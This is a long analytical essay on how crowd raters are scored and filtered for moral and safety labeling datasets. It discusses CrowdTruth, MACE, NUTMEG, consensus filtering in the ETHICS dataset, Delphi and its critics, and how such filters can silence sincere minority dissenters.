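UQS(*u*) is the clarity of item *u*, measured by how much its raters agree with one another, with better raters counting for more. If raters choose one label per item, the similarity of two raters is 1 when they chose the same label and 0 when they didn't. A rater's similarity to the rest is a cosine between 0 and 1, which is higher the more of the others' votes went to that rater's label. Each label also has a weight for how consistently raters use it. All scores start at 1, and software recalculates them until they stop changing.

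The penalty for dissent therefore depends on the item. *Finding the Ground-Truth from Multiple Labellers* (2021) gives the example of 20 raters of whom 19 choose the same label. The lone dissenter's score drops a lot, whereas raters on an evenly split item lose less. In the first round of calculation, the clarity of the 19–1 item is 0.90, because 171 of its 190 pairs of raters agree, while the clarity of a 10–10 item is only 0.47. Rater B's three dissents would lower B's score a little if those acts had split the crowd, and much more if B had been alone.

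Dumitrache and colleagues suggest that worker–worker agreement can help identify "communities of thought", or groups of like-minded raters. Agreement between individual pairs of raters can reveal such a group, but the score uses each rater's average agreement with everyone else, which puts a small group at a disadvantage. Suppose that 20 of 100 raters share a moral outlook, and that every item splits 80–20 along that line. Each rater in the larger group agrees with 79 of the 99 others, for a worker–worker agreement of 0.80, while each rater in the smaller group agrees with only 19, for 0.19. Multiplying by worker–unit agreement gives overall scores of 0.77 and 0.04. The next round gives low scorers less weight in the average, so the smaller group's worker–worker agreement falls from 0.19 to about 0.01. Real datasets won't split so neatly, but a minority whose members agree mainly with one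 another will face a milder form of the same feedback.

Dumitrache and colleagues use the score as a weight. For each item, they record the weighted share of raters who chose each label, which preserves some of the disagreement. Fleisig and colleagues report that researchers have also used CrowdTruth to remove raters.

### Why agreement might indicate competence

The usual reason for trusting scores like these resembles Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes a group that chooses by majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. If all voters have the same chance of being right, that chance is above half, and each voter is right or wrong independently of the others, then the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, approaching certainty. If each voter is right 60% of the time,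 the majority is right 65% of the time with 3 voters, 75% with 11 and 98% with 101.

A reliable majority can stand in for the missing answer key. Let *M* be the probability that the majority of the other raters is right, and *c* the probability that a particular rater is right. If the two are independent, the rater will match the majority with probability

*cM* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *M*) = (1 − *M*) + *c*(2*M* − 1)

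When *M* is 0.98, a rater who is right 90% of the time matches on 88% of items, and one who is right 60% of the time matches on 60%. Agreement is then a very good measure of competence. When *M* is 0.5, every rater matches on half the items, regardless of competence. Below 0.5, better raters match less often than worse ones.

The argument works if each item has one correct answer, raters are better than chance, and their errors are independent. These assumptions are plausible for tasks such as labeling photographs of cats.

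### Testing the assumptions on moral items

An answer is correct in the theorem's sense only if something other than the vote makes it so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this needn't be a moral fact independent of human beings, and that norms a society has already settled might be enough. But a developer can't define the correct label as whatever the majority of these raters says, because the majority would then be right by definition and the score would measure only conformity. A dataset meant to record what a population thinks also lacks a single correct label per item. Dawid and Skene's model and MACE, like the theorem, assume one true answer per item. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) relaxes this assumption to one true answer per group.

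Even if there are moral facts, a vague question can lead raters to disagree. Some may take "Is this wrong?" to mean "Would you blame the person?" and others "Should people avoid doing this?" A rater can then correctly answer the question as they understood it and still disagree with everyone else.

It is also hard to establish that raters are better than chance on a particular item. *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified* (Dietrich, 2008) gives the example of an innocent defendant who confesses in court to protect the real murderer. Judges who do well in most trials will probably get this one wrong, and an observer who doesn't know the truth can't tell that the case is misleading. Moral judgment may work the same way. People in a slaveholding society might have judged theft and lying well but slavery badly. Scoring them by agreement would have given abolitionists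 lower scores for their correct judgments about slavery.

Dietrich argues that we can defend assuming competence or independence, but not both at once. Across a wide range of questions, voters may well be right more often than not, but their errors cluster because a misleading question misleads many of them. If we instead consider one question and hold fixed everything that influences all the voters, their errors may be independent, but we no longer know that the voters do better than chance on that question.

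A later version of the theorem allows for misleading questions and reaches a more modest conclusion, that the majority of a very large group is right about as often as the circumstances are not misleading. If 85 of 100 items are straightforward and 15 mislead most people, the majority will be right on about 85, however many raters the developer hires. A rater who is right on all 100 will then agree with the majority less often (on 85 items) than a rater who shares all of its mistakes (on 100).

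Raters can make the same errors without talking to one another. They may share a language, a religion or an education, and they all read the same short description of the act. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, show that jurors who have all seen the same evidence aren't independent in the way Condorcet's theorem requires, so a larger jury can't make up for misleading evidence.

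A bloc of raters with shared values is an extreme case. Suppose that 60 of 100 raters always give the same verdict as each other and are right on 60% of items. The other 40 judge independently, and each is right on 80%. The bloc decides every vote, so the majority verdict is right only 60% of the time. Bloc members agree with the majority on every item, whereas the independent raters agree with it on 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 56%. A cut-off of 75% agreement would keep the 60 worse judges and remove the 40 better ones. Dawid and Skene's model and MACE can have the same problem, because they assume that raters' errors are independent given the true answer and so treat the bloc's 60 identical labels as 60 separate pieces of evidence.

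The example so far assumes that there is a right answer. There may be no single right answer if the raters belong to two groups with different values, each internally consistent. The scores then depend on how many raters from each group signed up. If 60 raters come from one group and 40 from the other, the larger group looks more competent, and swapping those numbers reverses the ranking even though no one's views have changed.

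### Scoring only the items that nearly everyone judges alike

Defenders of agreement scoring can reasonably reply that raters should be scored only on items where almost all attentive people give the same answer. Dissent on those items is evidence of carelessness, whether or not the popular answer is morally correct. Suppose 10% of raters click at random between two labels, and 98% of attentive raters call a certain act wrong. A random clicker is 25 times as likely as an attentive rater to call the act "not wrong", so that answer raises the probability that the rater is careless from 10% to 74%. On an act that splits attentive raters 60–40, the less popular answer raises that probability only to 12%.

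This argument doesn't assume the majority is right, so the objections to the argument from Condorcet don't apply to it. But it doesn't help the developer identify who judges the contested items well. CrowdTruth goes part of the way toward the stricter proposal by giving unclear items less weight. It still gives a 10–10 item about half the weight of a 19–1 item, while the stricter proposal would give the 10–10 item none.

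To score raters this way, developers need enough labels to know which items are near-unanimous. If 70% of people consider an act wrong, three raters will all call it wrong about a third of the time, but at least 19 out of 20 raters will do so less than 1% of the time. Park and colleagues' three ratings per action would therefore be too few, though a developer could collect extra labels on a small subset of items.

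The scored items must also include some that nearly everyone calls wrong and some that nearly everyone calls acceptable. If nearly everyone called all of the items wrong, Rater A would get a perfect score.

A filter based on near-unanimous items can still wrongly flag raters if the pool is lopsided. Suppose members of a religious minority make up 3% of raters and all dissent on an item about blasphemy. The item can still show 97% agreement, and a filter based on it would flag the minority as careless. Developers who know the raters' backgrounds can check for this by measuring agreement within each group, but they can't do this for groups they never recruited.

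A single dissent also doesn't justify removing a rater. If 98% of attentive raters agree on an item, 18 out of 900 will sincerely dissent. A second dissent would raise the probability of carelessness to about 99%, but only if attentive people's dissents on different items are unrelated. Someone who considers killing animals murder may dissent on every item about farming, so the scored items should cover unrelated subjects. Those items would then work much like the unambiguous test questions that Fleisig and colleagues recommend using alongside labeling behavior.

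Suppose that five of the ten acts in the earlier example are near-unanimous, three "wrong" and two "not wrong", and that the sincere raters dissent from "wrong" verdicts only among the other five. B now matches on all five and A on only three, so the score correctly ranks B above A. C also matches on only three, because C dissents on both of the "not wrong" acts. The score therefore can't distinguish C, who read every item, from the clicker. Before dropping C, a developer would need other evidence, such as how long C spent on each item or what reasons C gives.

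## What agreement filters remove, and attempts to spare dissenters

Researchers can use invented raters to show how an agreement score might go wrong, but measuring how often it does requires a dataset that still contains its careless raters and identifies them. Few such datasets exist, because developers tend to delete the labels they reject. Fleisig and colleagues considered 22 datasets and could use only two.

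The first dataset, DICES-350, comes from *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) and contains 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. In the United States, 123 people judged the safety of every conversation, and the researchers marked 19 of these raters as low-quality. The second dataset comes from *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (Huang, Fleisig and Klein, 2023), which surveyed 207 Mechanical Turk workers about matters such as pay, privacy and rejected work. Fleisig and colleagues used 16 of the survey's questions and counted 40 of the workers as careless. Both datasets record opinions, so losing sincere dissenters would distort the results, although neither dataset is about everyday right and wrong.

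### A test on real careless raters

Fleisig and colleagues scored every rater with three of the methods from the previous section: MACE, CrowdTruth's worker quality score and average Cohen's kappa. They also gave each rater a random score for comparison. They then removed increasing numbers of the lowest scorers and checked how many raters each method had correctly classified as careless or genuine.

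A filter that removes nobody correctly classifies 104 of the 123 DICES raters (85%) and 81% of the survey's raters. Removing a careless rater adds one correct decision and removing a genuine one subtracts one, so a filter improves on this accuracy only if more than half of the raters it removes are careless.

On DICES, MACE and kappa did better than removing nobody as long as they removed fewer than 10% of the raters, and they did best at 2–4%. CrowdTruth and random removal quickly did worse than removing nobody. In the survey, no method did better than removing nobody, so at least half of the people each filter removed at every cut-off were genuine.

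The best cut-offs on DICES remove four percent of the 123 raters, or about five people. Even if all five were careless, 14 of the 19 careless raters would remain.

Fleisig and colleagues also measured how far each item's average label after filtering was from the average among genuine raters. In the survey, the three filters changed this error little while they removed fewer than 5% of raters, but increased it beyond that point. On DICES, CrowdTruth increased the error much faster than the other methods. The researchers conclude that developers should remove fewer than 5% of raters based on labeling behavior alone. This limit comes from two datasets, and a higher limit might be justified for a pool with far more careless raters, or more obvious ones.

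The filters also reduced the variety of labels on each item, and CrowdTruth reduced it most. This isn't always a bad sign, since removing people who click at random would reduce variety. But the careless raters who stood out in DICES gave unusually uniform answers, and removing people who always give the popular answer should make the remaining labels more varied.

### Fixed answers and random ones

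Fleisig and colleagues added simulated raters to see which kinds of carelessness the filters can catch. Some of these raters answered at random, and others always gave the dataset's most common answer.

| Invented raters | DICES-350 | Mechanical Turk survey |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | All three filters beat removing nobody | All three filters beat removing nobody |
| Always the most common answer | Only MACE beats removing nobody | No filter beats removing nobody |

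MACE sorted the fixed raters in DICES perfectly because it can learn that a particular rather than general pattern of carelessness, always pressing the same button, belongs to a given rater. It failed in the survey because most questions there had the same most common answer. A person who always chose that answer matched MACE's estimate of the truth nearly every time, so MACE rated them as highly competent.

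Most of the real careless raters were hard to tell from genuine ones by any of these measures. The few who stood out mostly repeated the same answer. Agreement filters therefore work best against random clicking, which seems to be the less common problem in these datasets. They can also mistake a sincere person with unusual views for a random clicker.

Developers still assume that careless people answer at random. For *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026), eight workers labeled each Reddit post as for Brexit, against it or neither. After noticing that some workers clicked randomly or followed a fixed pattern, the researchers flagged anyone who matched the majority of the other seven on fewer than 25% of posts. With three labels, a random clicker would match about 33% of the time and usually pass, and someone who always clicked "neither", by far the most common label, would pass easily. The check is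 therefore most likely to flag people who regularly contradict the majority.

Tests of new methods often have the same limitation. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) reports that several methods for estimating raters' reliability still worked well when careless raters made up 44% of the pool. But the researchers simulated those raters, and the main task was comparing the ages of faces, which has right answers. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether the same methods would spare a sincere dissenter on a moral question.

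### Who decided which raters were careless

Fleisig and colleagues warn that their lists of careless raters are themselves other people's judgments, and may be wrong about some raters.

Aroyo and colleagues flagged raters who worked suspiciously fast compared with others, and raters who gave every conversation the same label. The second criterion partly builds in the finding that careless raters tend to repeat an answer rather than choose at random, because some raters were flagged for doing so. Huang and colleagues instead identified spam manually by reading workers' answers to open questions. The cluster of very uniform careless raters is clearest in DICES, as we would expect if the same-label criterion helped produce it.

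The DICES list also removed a larger share of some groups than others. Comparing the pool before and after removal shows that it excluded 14 of the 61 men and 5 of the 62 women, and 6 of the 29 Black raters and none of the 22 Latine raters. Chance could explain some of these differences because the numbers are small. The men may also have been more careless, but if they tended to judge safety differently, removing more of them shifted the average.

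Agreement with the crowd was also a doubtful standard for judging raters in this dataset. Google's in-house safety experts disagreed with the majority on 34% of the conversations, nearly always with the experts saying "unsafe" and the crowd saying "safe". A rater who gave the expert's verdict every time would have matched the majority on only 66% of conversations, and an agreement filter might have flagged that rater as unreliable.

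Some developers now combine several kinds of evidence before they remove a rater. In *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), a study of safety ratings for AI-generated images, researchers flagged raters for signs such as failed attention checks, very short working times and few written comments. They then reviewed the flagged raters' work by hand and could keep a rater who had written thoughtful comments.

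Tracking disagreement over time can also help distinguish dissent from inattention. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) examined labels on political text in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. In every batch, raters split most often between "negative" and "neutral", which fits the indirect way that people often express criticism in Setswana politics. In batches 5 to 7, disagreement grew between all the labels at once, which suggests that raters had stopped paying attention. The same comparison could help with moral items, where a split over white lies that is present from the start probably reflects different views, and a sudden rise in disagreement about everything is probably due to fatigue.

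### Which groups lose raters

A filter that wrongly removes raters does more damage if they come mainly from one group. In the sentiment dataset that Prabhakaran and colleagues examined, the average kappa was 0.42 for White raters (standard deviation 0.26) and 0.37 for Black raters (standard deviation 0.27). If the scores in each group followed a bell curve, a cut-off at 0.3 would remove about 32% of White raters and 40% of Black raters, while a cut-off at 0 would remove about 5% and 9%. The lower cut-off would remove far fewer people but increase Black raters' risk of removal relative to White raters.

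Prabhakaran and colleagues found no significant difference in agreement with the majority between men and women or between political groups, although moderates scored slightly higher (0.42) than conservatives (0.40) or liberals (0.38). They left out groups with fewer than 50 raters, so their results don't cover the smallest minorities. Each rater labeled only about 40 items, so part of the spread in scores is chance.

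Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2024), in *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective*, filtered raters in two datasets where the raters' politics were known. One contained YouTube comments on American cable news, rated for offensiveness, and the other contained comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, rated for toxicity. They removed everyone whose CrowdTruth worker quality score was below 0.1, counted who was left, and measured agreement within each political group with Krippendorff's alpha.

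| Group | Removed, news comments | Alpha before and after | Removed, toxicity | Alpha before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 8 | 0.18, 0.24 | 3 | 0.28, 0.29 |
| Republicans | 9 | 0.14, 0.17 | 12 | 0.19, 0.31 |
| Independents | 8 | 0.21, 0.25 | 2 | 0.29, 0.29 |

The same cut-off removed almost equal numbers from the three groups in one dataset and mostly Republicans in the other, so a developer can't assume that a filter that was politically neutral on one dataset will be neutral on another. These are counts, so they don't show that a Republican was more likely to lose their labels. That also depends on how many people from each group took part.

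After filtering, Republicans in the toxicity data went from agreeing with one another least to agreeing most. The filter may have removed careless people who happened to be Republicans, or Republicans whose views differed from those of other raters, and either would raise agreement. Pandita and colleagues don't treat the increase as evidence of quality, and describe CrowdTruth as an algorithm designed to dissolve disagreement.

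Raters of the news comments also predicted what people with other politics would find offensive. Republicans agreed with one another more when predicting Democrats' reactions than when giving their own. Shared stereotypes can therefore produce more agreement than sincere opinions, which is a problem for any filter that rewards agreement.

### Giving each group its own answer

A filter that removes people because their group differs from the majority can instead compare them only with their own group. Ivey and colleagues do this with NUTMEG, an extension of MACE that gives each item a separate true answer for each group of raters. MACE's formula stays the same, except that *m* is 1 when the label is the true answer *for the rater's own group*, and 0 otherwise. Software estimates the groups' answers together with each rater's competence, θ, the probability that the rater is not being careless.

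Suppose a fifth of the raters are devout and call mocking a prophet wrong, while the rest call it acceptable. MACE would probably output "acceptable" and treat the devout raters' labels as careless. NUTMEG can record "wrong" for the devout group and "acceptable" for the rest without lowering anyone's competence score.

Ivey and colleagues tested NUTMEG on simulated data, where they knew everyone's true opinions. They created 500 items with two possible labels and 150 raters, 80% in a majority group and 20% in a minority. The groups held opposite opinions on some items, and raters differed in how often they were careless. Each item received five labels. As the groups disagreed on more items, the older methods became worse at recovering the minority's opinions, while NUTMEG recovered most of them. NUTMEG was almost as good as the older methods at recovering the majority's opinions.

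NUTMEG's competence scores had an average correlation of 0.81 with the raters' true competence, against 0.58 for MACE. These averages include simulations in which the groups disagreed on every item, where a model that allows only one truth inevitably does poorly. The correlations were similar for majority and minority raters, but MACE could still have underrated the minority, because subtracting the same amount from every minority rater's score doesn't change the correlation within that group.

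The simulation also follows NUTMEG's own assumptions, with attentive raters always giving their group's opinion and careless ones answering at random. Real groups are less uniform, and the careless raters who stood out in DICES answered less randomly. Even when these assumptions held, NUTMEG overestimated how often the groups disagreed when disagreement was rare. It could therefore make a few careless labels look like a minority's distinctive views.

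Recovering a small group's opinions takes many labels per item. In a second simulation, the majority and minority disagreed on 20% of items and raters were careless 10% of the time. When the minority made up 30% of raters, five labels per item were enough to recover its opinion on 92% of items. When it made up 10%, 15 labels per item were not enough to reach 92%. Copying the majority's true opinions would already be right about the minority on 80% of items, so 92% is a gain of only 12 percentage points.

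The main difficulty is that many items get no label from minority raters. If 15 of 150 raters belong to a minority and five people label each item, about 59% of items have no minority label. With 15 labels per item, about a fifth still have none. NUTMEG can fill the gaps using other items on which the remaining groups gave the same answers, but the results are guesses about what the minority would have said. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of ways to model disagreement, notes that models of this general type can struggle when labels are sparse.

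Ivey and colleagues then trained language models on real ratings of politeness and offensiveness, and measured how closely each model's predictions matched the spread of labels from new raters in each group. For politeness, models trained on NUTMEG's output did better than those trained on majority votes, MACE's output or every rater's unfiltered labels. For offensiveness, which is closer to moral judgment, the models did not differ significantly.

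Ivey and colleagues think the demographic groups may not have differed systematically in what they found offensive. When they read through the items, they saw other kinds of disagreement, which can easily arise between people of the same age, race or gender. For example, some people might find an encouraging remark offensive because it contains a swear word, and others might excuse an unkind remark as sarcasm.

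### Whether the groups are the right ones

NUTMEG can spare dissenters only if the developer knows who belongs to which group. In the survey by Huang and colleagues, 52% of workers said that questions about their age led them to answer untruthfully, compared with about 42% for gender and 32% for education. Ivey and colleagues grouped raters by age, gender, education and race. Before training their models, they dropped groups that supplied 5% or less of the labels, so the raters whom a majority vote most easily overrides got no separate answer.

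Developers could instead infer groups from the labels themselves, as Ivey and colleagues suggest for datasets without demographic data. But raters who all give the same label to every item agree perfectly, so developers might mistake them for a community with shared views.

Some evidence suggests that standard demographic categories capture real differences between raters. In *Are we chasing ghosts?*, Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026) looked for polarized comments in four datasets about toxicity, hate speech and chatbot safety. A comment is polarized if its ratings cluster around two or more separate points. Gender and race consistently explained part of the polarization, and differences were larger between groups that were further apart, such as irreligious and very religious raters.

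Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos also found polarization that no grouping of raters could explain. In the two datasets with only about five raters per comment, some comments stayed polarized in every possible subgroup of three or more raters. They suspect that those raters included too few members of the relevant groups, or none. They estimate that up to 20 raters per comment are enough to attribute polarization reliably, but many datasets have only three to five.

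The other assumption is that members of a group think alike, and Pandita and colleagues' results count against this for American political groups. Before filtering, Republicans who rated the news comments agreed slightly less with one another (an alpha of 0.139) than with everyone else (0.154 on a comparable measure). Democrats agreed more with one another than with everyone else, but only somewhat (0.176 against 0.148). A single "Republican answer" or "Democratic answer" would misrepresent many of the people it was meant to protect.

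This matters most for dissenters within a minority. Suppose a devout rater sides with the secular majority on a quarter of the acts that other devout raters call wrong, and agrees with the devout on everything else. By the same arithmetic as for MACE, NUTMEG would estimate that this rater is careless 25% of the time. The same labels might have scored better if the developer had placed the rater in the majority group. NUTMEG preserves the typical view in each group, but treats departures from it much as MACE treats departures from the majority.

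### Asking raters for their reasons

Asking raters to explain their labels can help spare individual dissenters even when their group is unknown. In the VariErr experiment, Weber-Genzel and colleagues counted a label as an error if nobody who had chosen it later stood by their reason. This lets researchers check how well a label's unpopularity predicts error.

An earlier crowd of 100 workers had labeled the same items. Of the 100 labels least popular with that crowd, 35 were errors. A random 100 labels would have included about 15 errors, so unpopularity did help identify them. But at least one person still stood by each of the other 65 labels. Deleting all 100 would have removed mostly considered judgments, even though the task was about logic and not morality.

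The number of labels removed depends on who checks the reasons. When raters checked their own, they withdrew 129 of the 878 distinct labels the group had given to the items. Weber-Genzel and colleagues also tried a rule that kept a reason if at least two of the other three people said it made sense, which would have removed 236 labels. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.35 before any checking, 0.50 after raters checked their own reasons and 0.69 when their peers decided.

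Peers may have caught mistakes that the original raters missed, but they can also approve a reason that a rater has withdrawn. In one item, a passage says that a newspaper might charge as little as 5 or 6 cents to include an advertisement, and raters judged the claim that the price can reach $5. One rater said the passage contradicted the claim. A month later, that rater rejected their own reason, but two of the other three raters accepted it.

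Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed these data in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*. Besides the effects of difficult items, passing lapses and raters' stable tendencies, they found evidence that judgments depended on the pairing of labeler and judge. Some judges were more inclined to accept certain colleagues' reasons, even though the reasons were anonymous and the group was small and similarly trained.

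This would probably be worse on moral questions. Suppose Chloe, who earlier called insincere praise wrong, explains that lying is always wrong. Ana and Ben think kind lies are fine, and might answer that Chloe's reason makes no sense. A rule that lets peers decide would then remove her label because of a moral disagreement. The rule Weber-Genzel and colleagues adopted would keep the label as long as Chloe still stood by it.

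Judges could answer a narrower question, such as whether the reason refers to what happens in the item. Ana and Ben could agree that Chloe had read about the cooking and noticed the lie, whatever they thought of the verdict. They would still need some discipline to accept a reason they found repugnant, or one that appealed to a religion they didn't share. A language model wouldn't be a neutral judge, because its training shapes which reasons it treats as reasonable. In the VariErr data, which covers logical inferences rather than moral judgments, GPT-4, a model from 2023, nearly matched the human peers at picking out the 100 most likely errors but was clearly worse at ranking all the labels.

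Written reasons are also easier to fake than they used to be. Huang and colleagues found that open questions were the easiest way to spot careless workers, but warned that text generators could change this. They cite a 2023 study estimating that 33–46% of Mechanical Turk workers used a language model for a summarizing task. Someone who hasn't read an item can now paste it into a chatbot and submit a sensible reason for whatever label they clicked.

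The method is also slow. Each of the four raters, three graduate students and one researcher on the project, spent about 41 hours on 500 items, or roughly 20 minutes of combined work per item. A developer with tens of thousands of moral items wouldn't have time to do this for all of them, but could ask for reasons only from raters with low agreement scores before deciding whether to remove those raters.

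## Removing disputed cases instead of raters

In consensus filtering, a developer can drop the items on which raters disagree too much instead of deciding which raters to trust. Every rater's labels on the remaining items still count. In the earlier example of Ana, Ben and Chloe, a rule requiring unanimity would delete insincere praise and the missed wedding, the two items on which Chloe dissented. The developer wouldn't need to know whether Chloe was strict or careless.

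Removing the white-lie item would keep Chloe in the rater pool but discard her judgment of it, along with Ana's and Ben's. The only items left would be reading a partner's messages and leaving a restaurant without paying, both labeled "wrong". A model trained on them would get no examples of white lies or of acceptable behavior. Agreement among the three raters would rise from 67% to 100% without anyone changing a label, so, as with removing raters, higher agreement is not a sign of success.

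### The ETHICS dataset

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, built the ETHICS dataset almost entirely from cases that had passed a consensus filter. Its more than 130,000 examples cover justice, duties, virtues, well-being and commonsense morality, their term for everyday moral intuitions. They deliberately left out moral dilemmas. "I broke into a building" counts as wrong, even though a firefighter might have a good reason to do it. They also avoided divisive topics such as mercy killing and capital punishment, so some disputed cases were excluded before any filtering.

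For the short commonsense items, Mechanical Turk workers who had passed a qualification test wrote scenarios in pairs, one describing something clearly wrong and the other something not clearly wrong. Other workers then relabeled the examples, and the rule for keeping them varied by part:

| Part of ETHICS | Who judged each example | Rule for keeping it |
|---|---|---|
| Justice, duties, short commonsense items | 5 workers | At least 4 agree |
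| Virtues | 3 workers | All 3 agree |
| Well-being (ranking scenarios by pleasantness) | 7 workers | A majority agrees with every ranking in the set |
| Long commonsense items from Reddit | At least 100 votes | At least 95% for the same verdict |

The long items came from the same kind of forum posts as those in Scruples. Hendrycks and colleagues removed highly sexual or political posts, then counted votes by adding the upvotes on comments that gave a verdict. One person can upvote several comments, so 100 votes may come from fewer than 100 people.

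The workers were English speakers in the United States, Canada and Britain. To see whether culture mattered, Hendrycks and colleagues had ten workers in India relabel each short commonsense test item. The majority vote matched the dataset's label on 93.9% of items. The researchers suspect that many mismatches came from idioms and other misunderstandings rather than different values.

This result is weaker evidence of shared values than it seems. The Indian workers saw only items that had passed the filter, so the comparison leaves out the cases on which Western raters disagreed, where cultures might differ most. Taking a majority vote also hides dissent, because an item counts as a full match even if only six of the ten Indian workers agreed with the label. On the other hand, a second panel of Americans would also have differed from the dataset on some items, so not all of the remaining 6%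 is due to differences between countries.

The best model that Hendrycks and colleagues trained in 2020 matched the labels on 90.4% of ordinary commonsense test items, but on only 63.4% of a harder set. They chose the harder items from those that two small models most often got wrong. They describe an extra round of consensus cleaning for the ordinary test set, but not for the hard one. Some of the hard items may therefore have doubtful labels, and a model that had learned the usual verdicts would be marked wrong on them.

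Hendrycks and colleagues also tested whether models could recognize disputed cases, using about 1,000 Reddit anecdotes on which votes had split between 40–60 and 60–40. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a model is less certain about a randomly chosen disputed anecdote than about a randomly chosen clear one. The three models scored 56%, 58% and 69%, compared with 50% for guessing. The scores may be low partly because the models were trained only on clear cases, but the study had no model trained on disputed cases for comparison.

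These scores are out of date, and today's leading models are far more capable. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the failures of early systems partly to trouble processing the task. It also cites a 2024 study that gave models the dilemmas from the Moral Machine, an experiment about whom a self-driving car should spare. Larger models came close to people's overall preferences, but their choices were almost deterministic where people's preferences were graded. So as models got better at predicting the popular verdict, they didn't become equally good at reflecting how many people disagree with it.

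### What "four out of five agree" lets through

A filter based on five raters can only estimate how divided a population is. Suppose a share *p* of the pool considers an act wrong and five raters come from the pool at random. The chance that at least four of them agree, in either direction, is

*p*⁵ + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)⁵ + 5(1 − *p*)⁴*p*

The first two terms cover five or four raters answering "wrong", and the last two cover five or four answering "not wrong".

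This assumes the rule requires any four raters to agree, which is the plainest reading of Hendrycks and colleagues' description. They may also have required the four to match the label the item's writer intended. The last column shows the effect of that requirement if the writer comes from the same pool as the raters and labels the item by their own view.

| Split of opinion in the pool | Survives if any four agree | Survives if four match the writer |
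|---|---|---|
| 95–5 | 98% | 93% |
| 90–10 | 92% | 83% |
| 80–20 | 74% | 59% |
| 70–30 | 56% | 38% |
| 60–40 | 42% | 24% |
| 50–50 | 37.5% | 19% |

More than a third of evenly divided items pass the looser rule, and chance decides their labels. Among items with a 60–40 split that pass, about one in five is labeled with the minority's verdict. The stricter reading halves the share of evenly divided items that pass.

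The number of disputed items that pass the filter by chance depends on what the writers produce. Suppose they write 900 clear items that split the rater pool 95–5 and 100 disputed items that split it 60–40. If the filter keeps items on which at least four of five raters agree, about 880 of the clear items and 42 of the disputed ones survive, which cuts the disputed share from 10% to just under 5%. About nine of those 42 have the less popular label. ETHICS probably has a smaller share of disputed items than this, because Hendrycks and colleagues asked its writers for clear cases.

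The filter also doesn't prevent minorities from being outvoted. If a fifth of the pool shares a religious objection to some act, raters split 80–20 on the item, and it survives about three quarters of the time. When it does, its label matches the majority's view 99% of the time, so the minority's view is lost just as it would be under an ordinary majority vote.

Requiring a few raters to agree unanimously is a crude way to remove disputed cases. The three-out-of-three rule for virtues would keep 25% of evenly split items, fewer than the four-out-of-five rule would, but it would discard 27% of items that split 90–10. More votes distinguish disputed items from lopsided ones much better. If Reddit users voted independently, an anecdote that split opinion 70–30 would almost never reach 95% agreement among 100 voters. Even a 90–10 anecdote would reach it only about 6% of the time, so this rule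 leaves only cases on which hardly anyone disagrees. But Reddit users can see one another's comments and may follow the popular verdict, so some anecdotes may look more one-sided than they are.

### Delphi and its critics

Labels that pass a filter can be reused in projects far removed from the original votes. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) reused short commonsense items from ETHICS to train Delphi, a model that gives a moral verdict on a described situation, such as "it's bad" for "helping a friend spread fake news". They assembled its training data, the Commonsense Norm Bank, from existing datasets and kept the original judgments unchanged. ETHICS supplied 20,948 of the roughly 1.7 million examples, just over 1%, and most of the rest came from Social-Chem-101.

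The ETHICS labels also changed meaning when Delphi reused them. In ETHICS, each item is labeled either clearly wrong or not clearly wrong. Delphi's answers had to be in words, so its developers replaced each label with a phrase from a list. They labeled "I used the food with permission" as "it's good", although the original label meant only that four of five workers had not judged it clearly wrong.

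Delphi matched 92.8% of the judgments in a held-out part of the Norm Bank. In a later version of the work, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) report 79.5% for GPT-4, which was given no examples. Delphi had trained on almost 1.4 million examples from the same sources, so it may have scored higher partly because it had learned their conventions. The figures also don't show whose judgments the crowd's labels leave out.

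According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, visitors to Delphi's website soon found that they could easily get the model to produce racist, sexist and pro-genocide verdicts. The site added a disclaimer within days, and then terms that users had to accept.

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, argue that better accuracy wouldn't fix the underlying problem. When a crowd guessed the weight of an ox, the average guess was very close, and anyone could check it on a scale. They say moral verdicts can't be checked this way, so it is a category error to treat the average verdict as the correct one. They point to prejudice against Roma people, which majorities hold in some parts of Europe. They also object that Delphi's developers call it descriptive, meaning that it reports what people believe, even though it outputs verdicts about what people should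 do.

Talat and colleagues' third objection is that societies improve their morals through open disagreement, as they did over slavery and homosexuality. People need to be able to contest a norm and to know who is responsible for it, but no specific person holds or answers for a verdict that a model has derived from the judgments of thousands of strangers. Talat and colleagues add that many of their criticisms also apply to ETHICS.

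Consensus filtering makes the problem of moral change worse in one respect, because it tends to keep an item while nearly everyone shares a moral error about it and to delete the item once people begin to argue. If 95% of a society's raters approved of slavery, an item about whether slavery is acceptable would survive the four-out-of-five rule 98% of the time. Once abolitionists had persuaded half the population, the same item would survive only 37.5% of the time.

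In a revised version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues reply that describing moral opinion doesn't have to mean endorsing it. The World Values Survey has reported people's moral views since 1981 without recommending them. They also argue that people's judgments can be a useful basis for ethics even when they contradict each other. The philosopher John Rawls proposed in 1951 to look for patterns in many people's judgments, and later argued that principles of justice should correct those patterns. Jiang and colleagues also suggest that if there are objective moral truths, combining many judgments might approach them, just as the average of many guesses approaches the number of marbles in a jar.

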